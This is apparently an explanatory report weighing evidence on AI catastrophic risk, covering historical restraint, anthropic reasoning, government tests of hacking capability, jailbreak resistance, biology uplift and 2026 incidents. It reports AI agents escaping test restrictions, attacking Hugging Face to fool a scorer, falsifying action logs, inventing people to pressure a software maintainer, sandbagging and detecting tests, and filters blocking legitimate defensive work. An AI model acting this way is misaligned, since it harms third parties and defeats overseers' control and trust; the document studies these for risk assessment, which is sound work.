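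Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb reached a similar conclusion in 2016 from a much longer list of conflicts. In *Only the Dead* (2019), the political scientist Bear Braumoeller found no sign that wars had become less likely to escalate.

These critics showed that the data can't establish a decline, but there may still have been one. Pinker could be right about the causes of peace, and the evidence would look much as it does now. Even a proven decline would be weak evidence about the risk of extinction, because wars could become rarer while the worst possible war became deadlier.

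### Technologies that people held back

People have sometimes left useful but dangerous technologies alone when they were able to build them. The argument's third premise, that competitors can't risk waiting, is therefore not always true.

In the 1960s Sweden had the scientists and reactors to make nuclear weapons, and reason to fear a powerful neighbour, but it abandoned its weapons project. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them around 1990. The superpowers could have put nuclear weapons in orbit but agreed not to in 1967. In 1995 governments banned lasers designed to blind soldiers before armies had used them on any scale. Scientists first cloned a mammal from an adult cell in 1996, and 30 years later there is still no confirmed birth of a cloned human.

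Other pauses were temporary. In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different species. Researchers largely complied, met the next year at Asilomar in California to agree on precautions, and went back to work. The feared accidents did not happen, either because the precautions worked or because the danger had always been small. A scientist can also break a restraint that others still observe. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls as embryos. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sent him to prison.

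These technologies may not have been very tempting. Orbiting bombs would have been less accurate and harder to control than missiles on land. Few people want to clone themselves, and an army can manage without blinding lasers. Sweden could hope that the United States would defend it. These examples refute the claim that competition always overrides restraint, but they are weaker evidence about a technology that could make its owners both rich and dominant. AI companies already earn large sums from the systems they would have to hold back.

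Nuclear restraint is the most relevant example because countries gave up a real advantage. Restraint worked well enough because a tenth or eleventh nuclear power would have made the world more dangerous without ending it. If a single additional nuclear power could have destroyed everyone, the Non-Proliferation Treaty would have failed when India, Pakistan and North Korea built their bombs.

### What survivors can learn from surviving

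The seven cases in this history were hand-picked from the ones people remember. Ozone appears on nearly every list of successes because it is the most famous, and a writer who wanted to argue that safeguards fail could choose pesticides, plastics and antibiotic resistance instead. It would be fairer to choose the cases before looking at the outcomes, for example by taking every technology that a government's scientific advisers had called potentially catastrophic by a certain date. Even that list would omit dangers that somebody quietly prevented. It would therefore be a mistake to calculate an average delay or a success rate from these seven cases and apply it to AI.

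A more unusual bias affects estimates of the worst outcomes, because people can study only histories in which humanity survived, however dangerous the past was. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom named this effect in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) and argued that it makes people underestimate the rate of disasters that would probably have left no one to study them.

Suppose an event had a probability P of happening at some point in the past, and that people would have survived it with probability Q. Among the histories that still contain people, the share that includes the event is:

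PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

If the event has a 50 percent chance of happening (P) and people have a 10 percent chance of surviving it (Q), then out of 100 possible histories, 50 have no event, 5 have the event and survivors, and 45 have nobody left. The event appears in only 5 of the 55 histories with people in them, or 9 percent. Someone who estimated its frequency from those 55 histories would think it much rarer than it was. As Q approaches zero, the share of histories with survivors that include the event also approaches zero.

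Teruji Thomas disputes the conclusion in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), arguing that the unobservable histories don't bias estimates of risk in this way. A simple argument for his view is that survival is itself evidence of lower risk. Suppose two theories seem equally likely at first, but humanity had a 90 percent chance of dying out by now on the first and a 1 percent chance on the second. Survival was about ten times as likely on the second theory, so someone who learns that humanity survived should give that theory a 91 percent chance of being true. Similarly, a prisoner who survives a firing squad should suspect that the marksmen missed on purpose, even though he couldn't have wondered about it if they had killed him.

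The disagreement is over whether people should treat their own existence as something they have learned or as a precondition for asking the question. The firing squad example makes the first view more convincing. But the choice matters less than it might seem for most of the cases above, because most nuclear wars would have left survivors. If the chance of a nuclear war (P) were 50 percent and the chance of humanity surviving it (Q) were 90 percent, the war would appear in 47 percent of the surviving histories, so the shadow would hide almost nothing. On either view, the absence of a nuclear war since 1945 is evidence that the risk is low, but the evidence is limited because 81 years is a short time.

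A long record can support a much firmer conclusion. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (2019), by Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall, uses the roughly 200,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has existed to limit the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids and volcanic eruptions. If that risk were 1 in 87,000, our species would have had only a 10 percent chance of surviving this long, so the true risk is probably lower. The genus *Homo*, which includes our extinct relatives, has lasted roughly ten times as long, and the same reasoning gives a risk below 1 in 870,000 a year.

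They also tested whether the anthropic shadow had distorted these limits and found that unlikely. Roughly, if natural extinction were common and intelligent observers could have appeared early, most observers would live near the beginning of their species' history, rather than 200,000 years into it, as we do. The limits also agree with how long other mammal species have typically lasted.

Snyder-Beattie and his colleagues stress that their result offers no such guarantee about dangers our ancestors never faced. The same calculation gives little reassurance when applied to recent history. For nuclear weapons, which we have survived for 81 years, it puts the yearly chance of extinction below about 2.8 percent, but a yearly chance near that limit would still make extinction almost certain within two centuries. For a technology that has existed for ten years, the limit is about 21 percent a year.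 The calculation can't set a useful limit for superintelligence, because nobody has built it and there are no years of survival to count.

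## Controlled tests of AI capabilities and safeguards

Researchers can measure whether the dangerous abilities of current AI systems are improving faster than their safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that had tested more than 30 AI systems by late 2025, has measured both.

### The length of hacking tasks

AISI tracks AI progress in hacking with a fixed set of tasks in which a model must find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. It estimates how long a human expert would need for each task, and timed experts on more than a third of them. It calculates how long a task can be before a model's success rate drops below a chosen level, such as 80 percent. By this measure, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 could handle tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

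AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, found that the length of tasks the best models could complete with a 50 percent success rate rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. Over a year, these rates multiply the length by 2.8 and 5.9 respectively. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, beat both trends.

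AISI can't tell how far those two models are above the trend, because its tasks are too short. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI also limits how much text a model may process on each task. Without that limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate how long a task they can complete, so its figures understate what they can do. However, AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its cyber evaluations, which could make the figures too high.

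The trend itself seems fairly solid. Leaving any one model out of the February calculation gives a doubling time of 4.1 to 5.0 months. AISI also gets 4.2 months from the results of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models on software tasks.

### A hardened practice network

A real attack on a company takes many steps in the right order, and in 2025 models rarely managed that. AISI tests this ability on practice networks called cyber ranges. In April 2026 AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small and weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder networks in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC).

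The hardest test so far is Zero Energy, which imitates a company doing sensitive research. It has stronger security, and AISI planted no route for an attacker to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into it without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 before an unrelated fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

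Shanklin (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, reports that AISI had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer". GPT-6.2 Astra's median time was 15.4 hours, about three times the figure in that headline, and its median cost was $168. GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and $429. Those figures come from Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, who also lists the ways in which the test was easier than a real attack:

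- The models ran without the safeguards that apply to their public versions.
- Automated protection was running, but no person or AI system was responding to alarms.
- One of Windows' security features was off for technical reasons.
- A mistake in the network's set-up gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.
- The network was small and had none of the cloud services that most organisations use.

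But the models might also have done better with more money, better supporting software or a human expert guiding them.

The absence of defenders matters because models have improved much less at avoiding detection than at exploiting software flaws. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent at finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but its evasion score was 52 percent, up from 51. Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. This need not contradict AISI's result, because the two evaluators used different targets and Zero Energy had no defenders.

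Even so, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, and its GPT-6 Astra completed every uninterrupted one. A model's failure on a test like this is weak evidence that its successor will fail too. The NCSC responded that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations" (*A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026)).

### The time it takes to defeat safeguards

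AI companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and many use separate software to block harmful answers. A jailbreak is a way of getting past these protections, and a universal jailbreak works on a wide range of requests. AISI's experts look for jailbreaks so that companies can fix the weaknesses. By late 2025, the experts had found universal jailbreaks for every system they had tested.

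The experts had to work much harder on some systems than on others. AISI compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests related to biological weapons. They needed 10 minutes to defeat the older system's safeguards and more than 7 hours to defeat the newer system's.

The time an expert needed to defeat the newest system rose 42-fold in six months, from ten minutes to seven hours, which means it doubled every 1.1 months. Over the same period, the length of hacking tasks that models can complete would have grown only 1.7-fold at AISI's slower estimate and 2.4-fold at its faster one. Taken at face value, these figures mean that safeguards are improving much faster than hacking capabilities. If the trend continued for another year, an expert would need more than 12,000 hours, or about six years of full-time work, to defeat the newest system.

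That forecast is unreliable because it extrapolates from only two systems. AISI doesn't name them, and they may come from companies that put very different amounts of work into safety. AISI found that simple, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some other recent systems, so a different pair could have shown safeguards getting worse. It also tested the safeguards with requests about biological misuse, which companies guard against more heavily than almost anything else. The capability figures come from hacking, where AISI usually found jailbreaks much more easily.

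The measurements of capabilities and safeguards also aren't in matching units. A model that can finish tasks twice as long isn't necessarily twice as dangerous, and a safeguard that takes twice as long to defeat doesn't necessarily stop twice as many people. Suppose 100 people want to misuse a model, of whom 90 would try for an hour and ten would try for a month. Raising the time needed from ten minutes to seven hours stops the 90. The safeguard now takes 42 times as long to defeat, but the number of people who get past it falls only tenfold, and the ten who remain may well be the most dangerous.

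Expert hours may also become a poor measure of how hard a system is to jailbreak, because attackers may be able to use computing power instead of an expert's time. In February 2026, AISI announced that it had automated the search for universal jailbreaks, even against the best-defended systems. Once one person finds a jailbreak, others can use it until the company fixes the weakness.

Neither rate measures how likely a catastrophe is, so these tests bear on two of the three readings of "outpace", peak damage and access, but not on yearly risk. A fairer comparison would track one quantity across many models, such as what it costs a novice to complete a particular dangerous task with the safeguards on. That cost falls as models become more capable and rises as safeguards improve, so its trend would show which was improving faster, at least for that task.

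### Safeguards depend on effort

AISI found that models' capability was only weakly related to how well they resisted attacks, though more capable models might be expected to resist better because they understand more about what a user is trying to do. It compared models' scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, with how often attacks from a public competition succeeded against them. Assuming a straight-line relationship, GPQA scores accounted for less than 10 percent of the variation in how well models resisted attack (R² = 0.097).

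AISI concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort and money a developer puts into them. A near-zero correlation can't prove this by itself, since something else could explain the differences between models. The better evidence is that a single model can be much harder to jailbreak on biological requests than on others. Its capability is the same in both cases, but the developer has put more work into the safeguards for biological requests.

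So developers can't expect safeguards to improve automatically as their models do. They can release a much more capable model with protections no better than the last one's, and competition gives them a reason to. But the result also counts against the idea that capability inevitably defeats safeguards, because some developers have made very capable models much harder to misuse by working on their safeguards.

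### What AI adds for a novice in biology

Researchers call the extra ability that AI gives a person "uplift". They usually measure it by comparing the results of a group given AI with those of a group given only the internet.

AISI asked non-experts to write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. The AI group had 4.7 times the internet group's odds of writing a feasible set, with a confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.9. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so this doesn't mean that 4.7 times as many people succeeded. If 20 percent of the internet group had succeeded, for example, 54 percent of the AI group would have.

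Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology questions and computer tasks. An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots. Ten of the novices had backgrounds such as English or philosophy, and the other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and on some tasks they beat experts.

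Earlier trials gave mixed results. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic found no significant uplift from Claude 3 in a 2024 trial with 30 experts, but a year later measured an uplift of 1.7 times for Claude Sonnet 4 and 2.5 times for the more capable Claude Opus 4.

None of these results shows that a novice could carry out the work. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of virology experts in early 2025 on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but nobody knew how much such a model would help a beginner in a laboratory. Two laboratory trials in 2025, with eight and ten participants, were far too small to settle the question.

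Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a much larger test. In the summer of 2025 they recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Everyone could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Participants worked without guidance on tasks that modelled how to build a virus from its genetic code, using a stand-in for a dangerous virus.

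Participants succeeded if they completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI (5.2 percent) completed all three, compared with five people without AI (6.6 percent). AI seemed to help most with growing cells, where 69 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the other group. The AI group also got further on average and had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

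These results don't prove that AI made no difference, because so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues pooled the data from all the tasks and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes a small hindrance and a substantial benefit, but probably rules out anything like the fourfold improvement on computer tasks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that compares the laboratory trial with Zhang and colleagues' study, suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work.

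The usual explanation for the difference is tacit knowledge, the practical skills that people learn by doing and can't easily pick up from text. If that is right, the barrier could outlast large improvements in AI. But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations with the AI models and found that the models often gave wrong advice. Models from 2026 gave better advice, so part of the barrier may already be gone.

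The trial gives this explanation some support. Growing cells depends heavily on practical skill, yet it was the task where AI seemed to help most. AI helped less with assembling DNA, where models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) draw on their own laboratory experience to argue that inexperience is a weak safeguard. However, both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, as a real attacker would. Only another laboratory trial could show whether better advice helps more novices succeed.

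More use of AI might not help much by itself. Hong and colleagues found that people who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. AISI did find a link between use and success in its laboratory studies, but this may be because more determined people both asked more questions and worked harder.

In Sotos's model, the median lifetime of a civilisation would fall from 700 years to 500 if AI multiplied the number of actors able to end civilisation by 1.4, and to about 170 if AI multiplied it by 4.16. However, neither trial measured the number of capable actors, and success at one stage of the work doesn't make someone able to end civilisation.

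### Screening orders for AI-redesigned toxins

AI can also weaken the screening of DNA orders, a safeguard that applies after a would-be attacker has a plan. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (*Science*, 2025), Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues used AI to redesign 72 harmful proteins, including toxins. They produced more than 70,000 versions with unfamiliar sequences that might still work, and ran them through four screening programs.

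The programs mostly looked for similarity to known dangerous sequences, and their results varied widely. The weakest missed more than three quarters of the redesigned versions. Wittmann and colleagues warned the developers before publishing, and the developers improved their software. After the changes, the programs caught an average of about 97 percent of the versions the researchers considered most likely to work.

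AI therefore opened a gap in a safeguard, and defenders closed most of it before anyone is known to have exploited it. This was easier because they found the weakness first and only a few organisations had to act, just by updating software. The remaining 3 percent is still a concern for a weapon that someone needs to use only once. But Wittmann and colleagues judged the redesigned proteins by computer and didn't make them, so nobody knows how many of those that got through would have been harmful.

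### Open-weight models and the time they give defenders

When a company keeps a model on its own computers, it can watch for misuse, ban users and repair weak safeguards after release. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters and run them elsewhere. AISI notes that users can cheaply remove such a model's trained refusals and switch off any monitoring software, and the developer can't repair copies that people already have.

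A developer can instead try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. The Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. Its predecessor had scored 33 percent, so the removal took away about a sixth of the improvement the new model would otherwise have made, and the new model was still far better at hacking.

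People may also be able to restore knowledge that was filtered out. In October 2026 AISI found that filtering the training data of open-weight models that work with proteins reduced the targeted abilities and left others intact, but that further training by a user might undo the reduction.

If nobody can permanently keep a dangerous capability out of open-weight models, the delay before these models acquire it becomes a safeguard. AISI uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when defenders learn of or anticipate a dangerous capability and when malicious people can use it in practice. Defenders can use this time to repair software, pass laws or prepare in other ways.

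The length of the buffer depends partly on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates the gap in hacking ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), by the researcher Sebastian Raschka, estimates the gap in general ability. The table compares their figures with AISI's.

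| Source | Ability | Period | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | General | Late 2025 | 4 to 8 |
| AISI | Hacking | Most of 2025 | 6 to 10 |
| AISI | Hacking | July 2026 | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI | Hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 |
| Raschka | General | December 2026 | About 3 |

These estimates use different tests and models, so they don't clearly show whether the gap is still shrinking. AISI's two figures for hacking are the best evidence that the gap narrowed between 2025 and mid-2026. If the length of hacking tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, a gap of four to seven months means open-weight models can complete tasks between about a third and just over half as long as those the best closed models can complete.

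GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November 2026. If the gap stays at four to seven months, an open-weight model with similar hacking ability will appear between about March and June 2027. That may be enough time to repair known software flaws, but it is too short for many laws to take effect. The US government's new policy on DNA screening, for example, takes 11 months to come fully into effect, longer than every estimate in the table.

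The delay before open-weight models match closed ones also doesn't protect against people who can already misuse the closed models. AISI's experts defeated the safeguards of every system they tested, so a skilled attacker may not have to wait for an open-weight model. Stronger safeguards on closed models therefore make the delay more useful, even if they can't prevent misuse forever.

Developers' own release tests can let the danger grow gradually. Before releasing its Beam model, the company Reflection tested whether Beam gave novices more help than Kimi K3 in planning how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concludes that neither model materially helps novices, but acknowledges that the trial was small, had one extreme result and involved no laboratory work. Such a trial could easily miss a real effect.

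Comparing a new model with existing ones makes sense for a single release, because an attacker could use an older model anyway. But if each of ten successive releases gave 10 percent more help than the one before, the tenth would give about 2.6 times as much help as the model before the first, even though each comparison would show only a small increase.

### Tests for loss of control

In most of these tests, a person tries to misuse an AI system. MIRI's argument for extinction concerns a system that acts against people on its own. Such a system would need different abilities, such as copying itself to other computers and hiding what it can do.

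AISI tests whether AI models can carry out the steps needed to copy themselves across the internet. On 11 simplified tasks, the success rate of the best models rose from under 5 percent in early 2023 to over 60 percent by summer 2025. They were better at the early steps, such as obtaining money and computing power, than at installing a copy and keeping it running. Copying itself in practice would be harder for a model, because it would have to complete the steps in sequence without anyone noticing.

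A model could also make itself look less dangerous by deliberately doing badly on tests, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI confirmed that models can do this when told to. It then used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 records of its past tests for signs of unprompted sandbagging, and found none. If the monitor could recognise every case, this would be good evidence that the true rate was below about 1 in 900.

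But AISI acknowledges that its monitor may miss some cases, and it found that such monitors become less accurate as tasks get harder. In a few records, models detected that they were in a test and behaved differently. This weakens the assumption that a model will behave the same way outside a test, though it doesn't show that the models were hiding anything.

Later results are less reassuring about how models behave when they have more freedom. In September 2026 AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations, and did so more often than earlier OpenAI models. Such attacks reach a target through software or services it relies on. The results show that a more capable model can be worse at staying within its limits, but not that it has the goal of taking over the world.

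## Incidents, defences and the speed of response

GPT-6 Astra's unauthorised attacks took place in simulations. But in the summer of 2026, AI agents being tested also acted against real companies and people. An agent is an AI model that uses software tools to work through a task in many steps, without waiting for a person to approve each step.

### Agents that acted outside their tests

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around both restrictions and, from 11 July, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An unreleased research model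 did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had set up without permission. About 700 of those agents joined the attack.

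The known harm was small for an attack on that scale. The Record reported that Hugging Face found the intruders had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials, but found no tampering with its public models and datasets. The agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says this didn't affect its customers' data or its products.

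Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent had broken in, four days before OpenAI realised that the agents responsible were its own. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. An alarm went off at OpenAI on 19 July, eight days after the break-in began, and the company publicly admitted responsibility on 21 July. It later acknowledged that one of its teams had seen early signs of the behaviour in late May.

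AI also helped the victim, Hugging Face, which used its own AI systems to detect the intrusion and reconstruct more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions in hours instead of days, according to Free Press Journal's *Explained* (2026). It had also tried to use leading AI models for the analysis, but their safety filters blocked some of the work. Filters that don't distinguish investigators from attackers make misuse harder, but they also hinder defence.

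The agents were trying to pass a test. Within hours of finding each other, they had worked out how to generate the hidden code for any task, but they expected the automated scorer to reject codes obtained by cheating. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked and so fool it. OpenAI's scorer didn't check for cheating, so the attack gained them nothing. Of the tasks they discussed on the message board, 93 percent came from a group of 198 that none of OpenAI's models had solved.

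This is evidence for one step in MIRI's argument, that capable systems will keep working around whatever blocks their goal. Some agents stopped their own tasks and collected passwords and access that might be useful to the group. Others looked for ways to alter the records of their actions, and METR found small falsifications in about 7 percent of the transcripts it checked. But some agents refused to take part, and one wrote that the activity was "clearly unethical". The investigators found agents that cheated on an exam and harmed a third party in the process, which is very different from having a lasting goal of taking over the world.

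OpenAI later tested its existing safeguards by running ExploitGym with the instructions and supporting software it uses for ChatGPT. In some cases, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. So useful safeguards were already available or within reach, and the delay was largely in applying them. Even a hundredfold reduction might not be enough, however. If it had applied equally to the 700 attackers, seven would have remained, and a single agent could share what it found with all the others.

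METR's investigation had limits. Three people spent six days at OpenAI and looked mostly at one week of activity. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says nothing important to its conclusions was lost except where the report notes otherwise. METR also admits that the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected its judgement in drafting and editing, but it stands by its conclusions.

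AISI had its own incident between 25 and 28 July, while testing seven models on hacking challenges. It had given them internet access and switched off some of the developers' filters to find out the most they could do. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) states that in 10 of the 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

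The worst case involved an agent that tried to slip harmful code into a piece of open-source software. It invented several people and used them to press the maintainer to approve the code, but a human reviewer refused. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July, up to three days after the behaviour began, and stopped all the runs within about an hour. AISI has found no real-world harm, but it says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being vigilant.

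Nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs, about one in five, included at least one of these actions. This doesn't show the model's normal rate of misbehaviour, because some of the tasks wrongly led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. The runs also weren't independent, since later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. AISI can't say to what extent the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

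Google disclosed a similar problem on 18 September. Its Gemini models had hacked three companies' systems in May without recognising that they were doing so, according to a summary in *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge* (Millar, 2026). The public learned of this about four months after it happened, but had learned of the attack on Hugging Face within five days and of OpenAI's part in it within ten.

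Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that models from Anthropic and Meta also reached real systems during security tests that summer. Most of the models got in by basic means. According to The Decoder, METR had earlier documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies, and it wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst.

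Until they do, nobody can calculate a rate from the published cases, because outsiders hear only of incidents that somebody noticed and chose to disclose. If companies notice half of all incidents and publish half of those, outsiders see a quarter. If better monitoring then lets the companies notice every incident, and they still publish half, the published number doubles even though the agents behave as before. A rising count could therefore mean that agents are behaving worse or that safeguards are improving.

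### Flaws that AI found for defenders

The ability to find flaws is also a safeguard. A digital signature lets a computer check who sent a message or software update and whether anyone has altered it. Large quantum computers could break the signature schemes in common use, so the US government has been choosing new ones. One candidate, HAWK, had survived two years of expert review.

On 28 July 2026 Anthropic announced, in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, that its Claude Mythos Preview model had worked with one researcher to find an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. The work took the model 60 hours and cost about $100,000. Each bit of key strength doubles the work an attacker must do, so halving a strength of 128 bits, for example, would make an attack about 18 billion billion times easier.

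HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude* (2026). Nobody was using HAWK, so nobody had to replace it. This is the best outcome a defender can hope for, and it depended on finding the weakness before HAWK became a standard. Otherwise, anyone with the same model and $100,000 might have found the weakness while banks and software companies relied on HAWK.

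Replacing a scheme already in use takes far longer. SHA-1, a method of producing short fingerprints of data, was once a standard part of digital signatures. Cryptographers published a serious attack on it in 2005, and in 2017 researchers produced two different files with the same fingerprint. The American standards agency, NIST, has told users to phase it out by the end of 2030, 25 years after the 2005 attack. Users had time to switch because the attack took 12 years to go from theory to practice. If AI shortens those years to weeks without also speeding up the replacement, a similar discovery could do much more harm.

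AI can also help remove flaws before anyone looks for them. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has a given property, with a computer checking every step of the proof. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had written such proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries in a project with Theorem. In some cases Claude first found and fixed bugs. Experts had needed 20 person-years to verify seL4, the core of an operating system.

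At the seL4 rate, 123 projects would have taken 2,460 person-years, but that comparison overstates the AI's achievement. The seL4 team proved that their code did everything its specification required, whereas many useful security proofs cover much less. One of the new proofs shows only that single-threaded test programs built from a particular library can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

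Even narrow proofs help defenders. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, defenders improve their position by repairing individual flaws, but a proof can rule out a whole class of flaws at once, including any that attackers have found and kept secret. Proofs also answer part of Cappelen and colleagues' objection that safety demands ever greater precision, because they cover every case within their limits, not just those someone has tested.

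### Fixing flaws before attackers use them

Most software has no such proof, so its users depend on repairs. AI has made these much more common. In November Richard Horne, the head of Britain's NCSC, said that the project behind Linux, a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month. He said AI was allowing people to find and fix flaws "faster than ever" (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

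But a repair protects only the people who install it, and publishing one can show attackers where the flaw is. Suppose a hospital installs updates 30 days after they come out. If attackers need 45 days to turn a published repair into a working attack, the hospital is safe. If AI cuts that to one day, the hospital is exposed for 29 days, even though defenders found the flaw first and the hospital installs updates as quickly as before. Von Neumann made the same point about nuclear weapons, that a defence can be possible and still arrive too late.

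The NCSC's advice on 1 December, issued after OpenAI's models had solved AISI's hardest hacking test, follows from this. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC told organisations to connect fewer systems to the internet and to install security updates within hours. Taking a system off the internet protects it against many unknown flaws at once, much as a mask works against many variants of a virus. Installing updates within hours is harder, because a faulty update can stop a hospital's computers from working.

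In September Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, warned that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. One likely reason is that an attacker whose AI fails can usually try again, while a defender whose AI wrongly shuts down a payment system has caused the damage the AI was meant to prevent. In AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, AISI and the NCSC suggest that defenders use AI to strengthen systems in advance, detect and investigate threats, and automate the response.

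Attacks lagged behind the new capabilities at first. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI would transform both attack and defence within months. By late September software makers were releasing fixes at record rates, but nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November officials still had not seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws found. Three weeks later the NCSC, the UK's cyber agency, reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*.

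These statements don't necessarily conflict. Criminals may be using AI to carry out familiar attacks more cheaply without exploiting many of the newly found flaws. The NCSC said that the attacks used no new weaknesses, and that the AI tools gave a typical attacker no capability they lacked before. The speed, scale and cost of attacks had changed, partly because cheap open-weight models had become good enough. So far, AI has more clearly increased the number of people who can cause this kind of harm than the worst damage they can do, and ordinary precautions still work against it.

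### The Binance theft

If attackers and defenders can find software flaws equally well, attackers may turn to other weaknesses. A commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank, suggests that the advantage would shift to areas where people still add something, such as niche skills and insider threats. The largest theft of 2026 fits that description, but how much AI contributed is disputed.

In late October hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea, as The Record reported in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). According to Futurism's account of Binance's own investigation, the thieves prepared for months, held sham job interviews and hijacked an AI tool.

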